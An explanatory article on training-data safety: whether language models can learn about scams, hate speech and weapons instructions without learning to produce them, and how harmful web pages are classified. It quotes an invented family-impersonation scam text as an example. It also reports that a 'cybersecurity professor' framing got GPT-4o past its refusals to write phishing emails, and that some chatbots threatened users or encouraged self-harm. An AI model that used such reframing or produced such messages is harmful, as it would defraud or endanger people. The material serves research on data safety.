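# Learning about harmful material versus learning to reproduce it in language models

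## What is the difference between knowing about harmful material and reproducing it?

Language models, which are programs that write text, acquire most of their abilities from very large collections of human writing, much of it from the web. Some of that writing is abusive, fraudulent or dangerous. Developers can leave it in the training data, delete it, or rewrite it so that the same ideas appear with context, explanation or warning. Rewriting makes sense only if a model can learn about harmful material without learning to reproduce it, much as a teacher can know what a racist insult is and why it wounds, and never use one. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) argues for rewriting because deletion risks discarding valuable information along with the harm. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes the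 aim as a model that "knows about" a harmful topic but learns about it from text that discourages acting on it in unsafe ways.

Here are two invented texts on one subject. A fraudster might send this:

> Hi Mum, I dropped my phone in the sink so this is my new number. I can't get into my bank and the rent is due at 5. Could you send £640 to my flatmate? I'll pay you back tomorrow x

And an encyclopedia might carry this:

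> In the family-impersonation scam, a fraudster texts strangers and claims to be their son or daughter with a broken phone. The broken phone explains the unfamiliar number, and the fraudster says a bill is urgent so that the victim has little time to check. Banks advise people to call the relative's old number before they send money.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next, which means lowering the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the tokens of the text. That formula has no term for whether the text is honest or kind. Training on the scam message directly teaches the model to write scam messages, for example by making some mention of a new number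 more likely after "I dropped my phone", and training on the encyclopedia paragraph directly teaches it to write encyclopedia paragraphs. The message may also help the model explain the fraud, and the paragraph may also help it commit one, but that depends on how the model generalises, which the formula does not determine.

A model at the end of pretraining is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, so if it is given half a scam message, it will probably write the other half. Developers then use post-training to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. But as Maini and colleagues write, "alignment is *not* unlearning", so a model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it.

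### Recognition, capability and propensity

Philosophers dispute whether language models know anything. According to *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), a bare model doesn't "really" know anything, because at bottom it only predicts sequences. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, grant it "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, prefers to speak of tacit knowledge, which one can attribute to a system without explicit rules. For safety purposes, a modest sense of knowing is enough. A model *recognises* scams if it can reliably pick them out and explain what makes them scams.

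Recognising harmful material is also an ability, but it is worth distinguishing from the ability to produce it. *Capability* here means what a model can produce when somebody asks, prompts or trains it to. *Propensity* means what it tends to produce without special effort to elicit it. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) informally make the same distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, and note that the EU's code of practice for AI also refers to propensities.

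Recognition, capability and propensity each need a separate test. For recognition, an evaluator could show the model a hundred text messages, half of them fraudulent, and ask which are scams and why. For capability, the evaluator would try hard to get the model to write a convincing scam message, using prompts, worked examples or further training, and judge the best results. For propensity, the evaluator would set ordinary tasks, such as continuing a text from an unknown number or answering a plain request, and count how often the model writes a scam.

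A model's ability to recognise harmful material, its ability to produce it, and its propensity to produce it can vary separately. A spam filter recognises scams but can't write them. A base model that has seen thousands of scam messages, but hardly any discussion of them, might write fluent ones and do badly when asked which messages are fraudulent. An assistant after post-training may recognise scams and be able to write them, but decline nearly every time. A small model with no safety training may comply with every request but produce unconvincing messages. Developers who rewrite their data hope for high recognition and low propensity. Capability is harder to separate from recognition, since a model that understands a scam well enough to explain it may be close to being able to write one.

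Capability is also harder to rule out than to show. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A language model that refuses has not tried, so refusals are evidence about propensity but little evidence about capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are in general not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *Position* that treating even a good score as evidence of capability assumes a theory of what it means to be capable at the task.

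Abilities and tendencies can also be modelled differently. In the standard model from educational testing, the probability of success on a task rises steadily with ability: P = σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the ability, b the difficulty, a the sharpness of the transition and σ the S-shaped logistic function. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that tendencies don't behave like this. It multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, roughly P = A·σ(a(θ − bₗ))·σ(a(bᵤ − θ)), so that success peaks when the tendency θ lies between a lower limit bₗ and an upper limit bᵤ; the factor A scales the peak to 1. Willingness to discuss fraud fits this pattern, since a language model with too little of it won't tell a worried pensioner how a scam works, and one with too much will draft the scam message for a fraudster.

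Romero-Alvarado and colleagues applied the formula to six families of models, using prompts to shift the models' tendencies. They found that capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either alone, which is decent evidence that the distinction is useful. But the four tendencies they studied were mild, including risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, so the result may not extend to hate speech or fraud.

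### The parts of a harmful document

A harmful document has several features, and the two texts about the scam share some of them. The *topic* is what the document is about. The *facts* are the claims a reader could take away, and the *procedure* is the order of steps, with any quantities and conditions. The *stance* is the attitude expressed toward what is described, and the *voice* is the document's manner and apparent author. The *technical content* is whatever in the facts and procedure would help someone carry out the act.

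| Part | Scam message | Encyclopedia paragraph | Aim of reframing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Family-impersonation fraud, never named | The same, named | Keep |
| Facts | Implicit (a new number explains an unknown sender) | Explicit | Keep |
| Procedure | Carried out | Described in order | Unclear |
| Stance | Sincere on the surface, fraudulent in purpose | Neutral, with a warning | Change |
| Voice | A harried son or daughter | A reference work | Change |

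Deleting a document removes all five parts from it, but the topic may well remain in many others, and a very common fact almost certainly will. Reframing, which rewrites a harmful document with context or a warning, is selective. According to Sam and colleagues, the rewriter should preserve useful factual or domain knowledge and add context that presents the material as risky or inappropriate to carry out.

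That instruction gives the least guidance on the procedure row. Sam and colleagues want the rewritten passages to cover when it is permissible to discuss a behaviour "at a high level", which suggests leaving out the detailed steps. But their stated goal is to retain conceptual coverage, and for some subjects the steps are most of the content. A rewriter who turns the scam message into the encyclopedia paragraph makes the procedure more explicit than it was in the message.

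The use-mention distinction from philosophy of language covers part of this difference. To *use* a word is to speak with it, as in "Bananas have a peel"; to *mention* it is to speak about it, as in "'Bananas' has seven letters". *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to online abuse and misinformation. For example, one person posts that a vaccine is an experimental gene therapy, and another repeats the phrase to call it inaccurate. Both posts contain the same words, but only the first person is asserting the claim. Writers often omit quotation marks in informal text, so a reader has to infer from the rest of the sentence who is asserting what.

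Mentioning harmful words does not always signal disapproval, since an admirer can quote a slur with relish. The words also remain in the text. If the encyclopedia printed the scam message in full as an example, next-token prediction would still train the model on every token of it, though the surrounding text would tie those tokens to an explanatory setting. How much that setting restrains the model later is a question for experiments. In the pairs of statement and rebuttal that Gligorić and colleagues assembled, the longest run of shared words averaged only 3.44 words, so people who answer hateful or false claims usually repeat only a fragment. Technical content is different because a recipe is just as easy to follow when it appears in quotation marks.

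### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that doing something intelligently means first consulting truths about how to do it. A wit can make good jokes and detect bad ones without being able to give anyone the recipe, and a soldier can endorse all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy without being a shrewd general. Ryle's main argument was a regress. If every intelligent act required the agent to consider a rule first, then considering the rule would require an earlier act of considering, because picking the relevant rule out of thousands can itself be done well or stupidly. That earlier act would require another, and so on, so nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that knowing how is a disposition, or a complex of dispositions, and does not reduce to knowing that something is the case. He also held that we acquire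 the two differently, writing that "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated".

Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, replied that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, as *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* quotes it, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride, and she grasps this "under a practical mode of presentation". Defenders of this view answer the regress by denying that people must contemplate what they know to use it. For example, someone leaving a room uses the knowledge that turning the knob opens the door without thinking about it.

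Stanley and Williamson's account depends heavily on the idea of a "practical mode of presentation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains why with the case of a swimming instructor who points at a swimmer and tells a pupil, truly, "That is a way in which you could swim too". The pupil now knows the fact but may still be unable to swim. Stanley and Williamson's answer must be that the pupil doesn't know the fact under a practical mode of presentation. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that this can't solve the problem. Pavese tries to make the idea less obscure by comparing a practical representation of a task to a computer program, which breaks the task into steps the system can already execute.

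Everything a language model does is writing text, including the commands an AI agent uses to operate a computer. If Ryle is right, reading about scams teaches the model facts about them, but skill at writing them has to come from training that works like practice, which for next-token prediction means training on actual scam messages. Keeping the encyclopedia paragraph and removing the message would then withhold much of the skill. On Stanley and Williamson's view, the paragraph and the message differ in form, and the difference may be small for a language model, because a model that already writes worried texts from daughters and polite requests for money can carry out every step the paragraph describes. Pavese's version supports this more strongly, because the model already has the words it needs, unlike the swimming pupil at the poolside, who hasn't learned the strokes.

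Neither view is enough to predict what a given model will do, but both suggest where to look. Ryle would also deny that reproduction alone shows intelligence. A parrot might make the same remark as a humorist, but nobody would credit it with a sense of humour. Whether the model understands what it reproduces hardly matters for safety, because a mother who pays £640 in response to a fraudulent message loses the money even if the sender didn't understand fraud.

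The argument leads to a different conclusion for acts that take place outside text, such as picking a lock. The model states the method, and a person carries it out. That person needs only knowing-that from the model, and changing the stance or voice of the training text does not remove it.

### Two common measures

Researchers mostly compare models by one of two numbers. The first is a *toxicity score*, an automatic rating of how rude, hateful or threatening a text is. It often comes from the Perspective API, a web service that scores a passage from 0 to 1. Researchers let a model write many passages, score each one and report the average or the share above some threshold. This measures the model's propensity, mainly its propensity to write in a rude, hateful or threatening voice.

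Gligorić and colleagues found errors even there when they ran Perspective's toxicity rating on hateful statements and experts' rebuttals to them. It flagged 20% of the rebuttals as hateful and missed about 37% of the hateful statements, with margins of error of roughly 8 and 9 percentage points. The rating could therefore make a model that learned to discuss racism frankly look worse than it is, and make one that learned to be racist in polite prose look better. The scam message would very likely pass as harmless because it is affectionate and contains no rude words, and so would calm, accurate instructions for making a weapon.

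The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful prompts to which a model gives a harmful answer. It comes closer to measuring what people fear. Sam and colleagues measure it at three stages. They first give the base model the beginning of a harmful text and see how it continues. After post-training, they give the model harmful requests. They test it again after benign fine-tuning, here on school mathematics, because even harmless training can weaken earlier safety training.

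Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue, however, that aggregate rates of this general kind depend on the mixture of situations in the test and confuse propensity with capability or with refusal. For example, a model that answers half of all requests for scam messages and no requests about weapons would have an attack success rate of 40% on a test with 80 scam requests and 20 weapons requests, but 10% if the proportions were swapped. A fall in the rate is also ambiguous, because the model may have lost the ability, or may have kept it and become more likely to refuse. The two cases look identical until somebody rephrases the request or trains the refusals away. And if the judge marks each answer only as harmful or harmless, vague and mistaken instructions count as much as instructions that work.

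## Which harms lie in the words and which in the information?

An attack success rate gives a threat and a set of bomb-making instructions the same weight, although rewriting would affect them very differently. We can test whether a text's harm lies in its words or its information by changing its wording and stance, keeping the information, and checking whether the harm remains.

Suppose a man writes to a colleague, "I know you finish at six. I'll be waiting by your car." A police report might read, "The suspect wrote that he knew she finished at six and that he would be waiting by her car." The report contains every fact in the message but threatens nobody. By contrast, instructions for opening a padlock without its key remain usable when the text around them changes. A locksmith could introduce them with a warning, a novelist could give them to a burglar, or a preacher could condemn every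 step, and a reader could still use them to open the padlock.

In this wording test, the change has to include who is speaking and to whom, because a stalker who makes his messages more polite is still stalking. The test concerns a text's effect on the people who read or use it, not what a model learns from it in training. But a developer can use it before any experiment to see what a rewritten document still contains, and so what a model could still learn from it.

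### Doing harm by saying something

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people often use sentences to act. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence" is making a bet rather than describing one. Austin distinguished three acts that a speaker can perform with one sentence. The *locutionary act* is saying words with a certain meaning. The *illocutionary act* is what the speaker does in saying them, such as warning, ordering or threatening. The *perlocutionary act* is what the speaker brings about by saying them, such as frightening somebody. When the man in the example says where he will be, he also threatens his colleague, and the threat frightens her.

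Illocutionary acts succeed only in the right circumstances. A passer-by who smashes a bottle against a ship has not named it, and an actor who makes a promise on stage has not actually promised anything. Likewise, the police officer who repeats the man's words is not threatening anyone, which is why the threat disappears in the wording test.

Most harmful artifacts (texts that do harm when somebody sends, publishes or uses them) fit this pattern. The scammer who sends the message about the broken phone uses a false identity to request money, while the encyclopedia paragraph about the message deceives nobody. A fake review such as "Stayed here in May, spotless room" does harm because its writer poses as a guest. The same words printed under the heading "Reviews this hotel paid for" would serve as a warning. Disinformation presents a false claim as true, whereas a fact-checker repeats the claim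 to correct it, though some readers may remember the claim and forget the correction. Harassment often can't be identified from a single text. "Thinking of you" is a kind message the first time and a frightening one the two-hundredth, so tests for harassment should cover the whole campaign.

Hate speech is more contested. Rae Langton argued in *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993) that some speech subordinates people in Austin's illocutionary sense, so that the harm lies in the act of speaking and not only in its effects. Her clearest example is a legislator in apartheid South Africa who deprives black people of the vote by saying, while enacting the law, that they are not permitted to vote. Such speech ranks people as inferior, legitimates discrimination against them and takes away their powers and rights. But the legislator can do this only because he has authority, and Langton's wider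 target was pornography, whose makers hold no office. She suggested that they may have authority for part of their audience. Leslie Green replied in *Pornographizing, Subordinating, and Silencing* (1998) that pornography is low-status speech and that much more powerful speakers, such as the state, contradict it.

If Green is right, an anonymous racist post does not subordinate anyone in the way a statute does, although it may still insult, frighten or persuade. This dispute has limited bearing on rewriting, because a historian can quote the apartheid law without re-enacting it, or quote the racist post to explain it without endorsing it. Slurs are a partial exception, since many people find them wounding even inside quotation marks. Making the wording polite achieves little, so the rewriter has to change the stance. If a writer restates "they're animals" as a measured claim that some ethnic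 group is unfit to vote, the text still ranks people as inferior.

Austin had human speakers in mind, and a language model may not be able to threaten or promise anything. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, stress that AI systems are not persons, and they focus on speech that could create legal liability if a human had produced it. They also collect reports of chatbots that threatened users, urged one to leave his spouse and encouraged another to harm himself. A chatbot's threat may be as hollow by Austin's standards as an actor's promise on stage, but it can still frighten the person reading it. And when a fraudster texts someone a scam message written by a model, the message has a human speaker of the kind Austin had in mind.

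### How well model-written artifacts work

The best-studied artifact is the phishing email, a fraudulent message meant to get its recipient to click a link or give away a password. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one person. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 participants into four groups. In the control group, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails with a human in the loop. The automated emails therefore worked, but the study is too small to show that they matched the experts' emails. If the groups were about equal in size, each had some 25 people, and each figure has a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points.

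In a much larger field experiment, personalised phishing emails drew more clicks when a human wrote them than when a model did. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran the experiment as part of phishing-awareness training at a German university with 7,741 employees. Their software searched the web for each email address, had a locally hosted model summarise the first five results into a profile, and had another model write an email to fit. Of the 3,310 people who were sent these emails, 10.0% clicked. A senior researcher spent up to five minutes on research and two on writing for each target, and 24 of 99 people (24.2%) clicked. Generic emails drew clicks from 3.7% of recipients when a model wrote them and 4.1% when a human did.

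The comparison with generic emails somewhat overstates the benefit of personalisation. Employees about whom the web search found nothing received only generic emails, and among employees with public information, the generic emails drew between 3.3% and 7.6%, depending on the subgroup. On the other hand, everyone had been warned a week before the campaign began, and the attackers in this scenario used modest open models at a cost of about $0.03 per email. The human researcher needed 11 hours and 40 minutes for a hundred emails.

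*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) examined what makes such a message convincing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, wrote eight phishing emails for each of 180 working adults in the United States, at four levels of detail. The lowest level used only the name of the workplace. Higher levels added the person's name and job title, then their responsibilities, then a real coworker and a shared project. Across 1,436 ratings, convincingness rose by 2.40 points out of 100 per level. The odds that a participant chose "open the link" rose by 28% per level, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest.

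When explaining their ratings, participants said an email seemed credible if its details matched their duties and routines, and suspicious if a detail was wrong or vague or the request came through an unusual channel. They knew that every email was simulated and only stated what they would do, so the figures are weak evidence of how people respond to real phishing. But their explanations suggest that writing a good phishing email mostly takes knowledge of ordinary office life, which no filter for harmful text would remove. The study also illustrates the wording test, though it wasn't designed to. People read more than a thousand tailored phishing emails and nobody lost anything, because the survey presented them as examples and the links were dead.

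The relevant ability for propaganda and disinformation is persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than random members of the public did, 5.6 points further than the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters who had prepared the topics and could win up to £1,000.

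The researchers then limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, and its lead over debaters who had since received coaching fell to zero. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. People were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had made things up.

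In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and about four and a half months after the charity conversations they detected no effect on giving.

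Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their AI persuaders to provide information, and the systems used fewer emphatic words than the humans did. If the number of claims is what makes a text persuasive, a developer who rewrites ranting propaganda as calm, fact-filled exposition may be training the model on the more persuasive style. This is speculative, because the researchers did not test the number of claims separately, and they studied policy debates and charity appeals, not disinformation. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a calmer tone makes persuasive writing harmless.

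### Harm from true information

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He excluded false information and harm done by performative utterances in Austin's sense, such as a dictator's order to invade. The remaining harms are roughly those that the wording test fails to remove.

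It isn't quite the same class, however, because Bostrom distinguished several ways in which information travels, and some of them depend on presentation:

- A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The sequence is the same in a warning as in a manual.
- An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea without the details, which may be all that a well-prepared person needs. Even a high-level summary can carry it.
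- An *attention hazard* comes from pointing out which of many known possibilities is the most dangerous.
- A *template hazard* comes from offering a model to imitate, such as a bad role model.
- An *evocation hazard* comes from vivid presentation, which can stir up states of mind that dry prose would leave alone.
- A *signalling hazard* comes from what a message reveals about its sender, which hardly matters for training data.

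Rewriting can reduce the template and evocation hazards, for example by turning a boastful first-person account of a crime into a dull summary with a disapproving narrator. It doesn't reduce data hazards unless the rewriter deletes the data. Attention hazards might get worse, because a malicious reader can learn which methods to look for from a warning that a certain method is exceptionally dangerous and hard to detect. The original scam message didn't identify its trick as an effective one. Bostrom catalogues the hazards but doesn't measure how common or serious each one is, so the catalogue can't show which of these effects would dominate in a large body of rewritten text.

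### Instructions for crime

Lawyers have argued over similar material for decades. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh discussed speech containing information that makes crimes, civil wrongs or other harms easier to commit. His list of examples begins with textbooks and websites on making bombs, drugs and guns, followed by a thriller that includes the same kind of information for realism. Although a thriller is written in a very different voice from a textbook, Volokh grouped them together because a reader can take the method out of the story.

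Volokh would protect most such speech, because the same information helps law-abiding people work, protect themselves and argue about policy. Freedom to Tinker's *Recommended Reading* summarizes one of his exceptions as speech to a few people who the speaker knows are likely to use it for a crime. In *Does My Academic's Heart Good* (2005), he also repeats a colleague's account of two more exceptions, neither of which depends on tone. One is for information that creates "extraordinarily serious harms", and the other is for speech with virtually no noncriminal uses.

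Intent matters to the law. A federal statute that Volokh quotes in *Attorney General Nominee Eric Holder, the First Amendment, and Crime-Facilitating Speech* makes it an offence to teach someone to use an explosive while knowing that the person intends to commit a violent federal crime. The same lesson is legal in a course for quarry workers. Courts need to know the teacher's intent to decide who deserves punishment, but the explosive works equally well whatever the teacher intended. The good intentions of whoever rewrote the training data therefore do little to help a developer prevent an explosion. A user's intent is more useful when a chatbot is answering, because it replies to one person at a time, and that person may have just revealed a plan.

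The best-known American case on the subject shows how a text's stance can be distinguished from its technical content. In 1992 James Perry ordered *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, from a catalogue, and in 1993 he murdered three people for money, following many of its instructions. The victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin. A trial judge found the book "morally repugnant" but not an incitement to violence, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported. In 1997 the Court of Appeals ruled that this did not settle the matter. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it held that freedom of speech does not shield a publisher who has the specific purpose of assisting crime. The court cited both the exhaustive detail of the instructions and the book's explicit encouragement.

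Long passages of *Hit Man* encourage killing by flattering the reader, treating murder as a proof of manhood and describing ordinary people as sheep. A rewriter could remove all of this encouragement, and a wavering reader might then be less tempted, but the instructions Perry followed on the night of the murders would remain. The publisher had already tried a very weak form of reframing, a disclaimer reproduced in vLex's *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* that ended "For informational purposes only!"

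The appeal opinion in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, available on FindLaw, reprints several pages of the manual and surrounds them with condemnation and an account of the victims. Although this makes the opinion's stance very clear, at several points the judges still replaced a substance, a tool or a set of directions with a bracketed placeholder. Evidently they did not trust their disapproval to make those details safe.

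### Mixed cases

Malicious code is text that does harm when a computer runs it, and the computer ignores any comment condemning the program. Code resembles a recipe in this respect, but no reader has to understand code for it to work. Volokh noticed this difference when he asked whether courts should treat restrictions on source code as restrictions on speech or on a working device. He added that a plain English description of the algorithm would still be dangerous because it communicates to humans. Rewriting a virus as an English description therefore removes the working program but leaves an idea hazard. The rewrite protects less when the reader can program, and current language models program very well.

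Publishing the home address of a doctor who performs abortions may get the doctor killed, however neutral the wording. In 2004 the website IndyMedia posted the home addresses and hotels of delegates to a party convention. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Another Crime-Facilitating Speech controversy* observed that such a list may facilitate crime but also lets people protest lawfully outside the hotels. Rewriting a document doesn't reduce the danger if the address stays in. Deleting the address should work unusually well, because a model can't work out where a particular doctor lives from general knowledge, the way it can compose a scam, and the address may appear in only a few documents.

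Texts about self-harm often combine harmful wording and harmful information on the same page. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into safe, "topical" and "toxic". Under self-inflicted harm, their toxic label covers the romanticising of suicide methods, communities that promote anorexia, and instructions for substance abuse. A rewriter can remove the romanticising because it is a matter of stance. The facts about a method stay usable whatever text surrounds them, which is one reason guidelines for journalists advise against including them. The toxic label for illegal activities is just as mixed, covering both the promotion of drug markets and detailed guides to financial fraud. Sending every page with a toxic label to the same rewriter will therefore work well for some pages and hardly at all for others.

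Propaganda built on true facts is the hardest case. A newspaper could report every crime committed by members of one minority, accurately and without insults, and report no crimes by anyone else. Each article would pass any check for truth or toxicity. The harm comes from the selection, so rewording the articles wouldn't remove it. An editor can repair it only by adding information, such as how often other people commit the same crimes. Reframing can do this if the rewriter knows what is missing, but a rewriter who sees one article at a time can't notice the pattern.

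### Describing a scam and writing one

For harmful artifacts, the wording test gives an encouraging result, because removing the stance and voice removes the harm. But a model trained on rewritten scams may still be able to write scams as well as explain them. If it can already write ordinary family messages, it needs little more than the encyclopedia's account of the trick.

The phishing experiments support the same conclusion. Francia and colleagues gave GPT-4o a few facts about the recipient, some formatting rules, and a statement that it was a cybersecurity professor teaching students, but no sample phishing email. These instructions were enough to get usable emails from the model despite its post-training, so reframing the request overcame its refusals.

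Czybik and colleagues had more trouble because their smaller open models often failed to write well-structured emails. They therefore fine-tuned the models on phishing emails that GPT-4o had written for fictitious people. This fits Ryle's view that skill comes from practice. But an attacker can easily supply that practice by having a strong model write training examples for a weak one.

Neither experiment settles the question, because all these models had almost certainly read plenty of real scams in pretraining. A proper test would compare models that differ only in whether they saw the scams themselves or descriptions of them. The models that saw only descriptions might be less capable of producing text that depends on special vocabulary. A model can't use a slur or a coded extremist phrase that it has never encountered, and it can't learn one from a description that leaves it out. Threats,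 scams and fake reviews don't depend on special vocabulary, since they consist of ordinary sentences used for a bad purpose.

Reframing can more plausibly lower a model's propensity to produce harmful text, and how much this helps depends on whether the user wants that text. Users generally don't ask a chatbot to threaten them or encourage them to harm themselves, so making a model rarely do so unprompted removes most of the danger. Fraudsters who want a scam message will rephrase the request, supply examples or fine-tune an open model until they get it, so a lower propensity only adds some trouble and expense for them.

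| Harm | Does it survive a change of wording and stance? | Main source of the harm | What reframing could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats and harassment | No, apart from any private details | Voice, and who is addressing whom | Propensity; hardly capability |
| Hate speech | Mostly not, but politeness alone is no cure | Stance, and slurs | Propensity; some capability if the rewriter drops the slurs |
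| Scam messages and fake reviews | No | False identity | Propensity; hardly capability |
| Disinformation | Mostly not, if the rewriter corrects it | Assertion of false claims | Propensity to assert them; hardly the ability to invent more |
| Propaganda from true facts | Yes | Selection | Little, unless the rewriter adds the missing facts |
| Malicious code | Yes, while the code remains | Technical content that a computer can run | Little, unless the rewriter removes the code |
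| Private addresses | Yes | The address itself | Nothing, unless the rewriter removes the address |
| Self-harm material | Encouragement does not; methods do | Stance and technical content | The romantic tone; hardly the usefulness of the methods |
| Instructions for violence or weapons | Yes | Technical content | The encouragement; hardly the usefulness of the steps |

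## How can text about harm be told from text that does harm?

A developer has to find harmful pages before rewriting them. A history of lynching should stay in the training data as it is, a page that celebrates lynching is a candidate for rewriting, and a page of working bomb instructions may be better deleted. All three are about violence, so a method that detects only the topic would treat them alike. People can usually tell such pages apart by reading them, but C4, a widely used collection of English web text, contains 365 million pages. A program has to classify them instead, and its mistakes affect what the model learns.

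### Word lists and toxicity scores

The makers of C4 deleted every page that contained even one word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built without this filter and found that it had removed about 30 million pages. Going by the paper's totals, the removed pages were roughly three times as long as those that stayed, presumably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by subject, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

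A word list also misses hateful text written in polite words. Mendu and colleagues estimate that 2.1% of C4's pages still promote some kind of harm.

Toxicity scores reflect more than single words, but tools such as Perspective work best on a sentence or a short comment. To use Perspective on web pages, Mendu and colleagues cut each page into 500-character pieces, scored every piece and kept the highest score. This method found only 51% of the toxic pages. One reason may be that many toxic pages, like the scam message, contain nothing rude. Cutting pages up can also separate a quotation from the sentence that condemns it.

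Swearing misleads Perspective too. In *HateBench* (2025), Perspective correctly classified 81.5% of the non-hateful samples written by GPT-3.5 but only 46.3% of those written by GPT-4. GPT-4 swore in 53% of its non-hateful samples, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, note that Perspective is now deprecated and that platforms are turning to language models, which can apply a written policy.

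### Safe, topical and toxic pages

Mendu and colleagues wrote such a policy for training data. It covers five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation and conspiracy theories), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. For each kind, a page is *safe* if it is unrelated to the harm, *topical* if it discusses the harm, and *toxic* if it promotes the harm or helps cause it. For example, an article on why some people believe the earth is flat is topical, while a page spreading health disinformation is toxic. Maini and colleagues instead use a safety scale from 0 to 5, but a single scale makes it harder to separate a page's subject from the writer's attitude toward it.

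Two experts independently labelled 491 web pages under this policy. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, meaning they disagreed about a quarter as much as would be expected by chance. That is respectable for a judgment of intent, but since they disagreed on some pages, no classifier could have matched both of them on every page.

Mendu and colleagues then wrote a long prompt that had GPT-4o apply the policy to three million pages. A third came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and the rest from C4 and FineWeb, two filtered collections.

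| Collection | Toxic, any harm | Topical, any harm | Toxic, hate and violence | Topical, hate and violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

These percentages are approximate because the classifier makes errors. If a developer deleted every C4 page on a harmful subject, about three quarters of the deleted pages would be ones that only discuss it. For hate and violence, topical pages outnumber toxic ones by about nine to one in C4. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in ten of those topical pages would flag nearly as many of them as there are toxic pages.

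The policy sorts pages mainly by intent, so a topical label is weak evidence that a page's information is harmless. For example, tutorials on "ethical hacking" count as topical.

### How accurate the classifiers are

Mendu and colleagues report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines *precision* (P), the share of flagged pages that are toxic, and *recall* (R), the share of toxic pages that the classifier flags. F1 is 2PR/(P + R). It is 1 for a perfect classifier and low if either precision or recall is low, so a classifier can't score well by flagging everything or almost nothing.

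The prompted classifier had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 on the experts' pages, for an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.63 for Perspective. Its score may be somewhat inflated, since the researchers refined the prompt to do well on this evaluation. The same prompt worked much less well with other models. Google's Gemini 2 Flash had an F1 of 0.64, and the smaller Gemma 2 had only 0.35.

Running a large model over a whole web collection takes a lot of computation, so Mendu and colleagues also trained a small one, HarmFormer, on about 253,000 pages that the prompted classifier had labelled. HarmFormer's F1 was 0.85 on test pages that were also labelled by the prompted classifier rather than by the experts. The score therefore measures how well the small model imitates the large one, including its mistakes, and can't show that HarmFormer is the better classifier.

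On hate and violence, HarmFormer's F1 fell to 0.51, with a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.44. At those rates, for every 100 toxic pages of this kind, it would find 44 and wrongly flag about 31 other pages. The prompted classifier scored an F1 of 0.67 on the same category, measured against the experts' labels.

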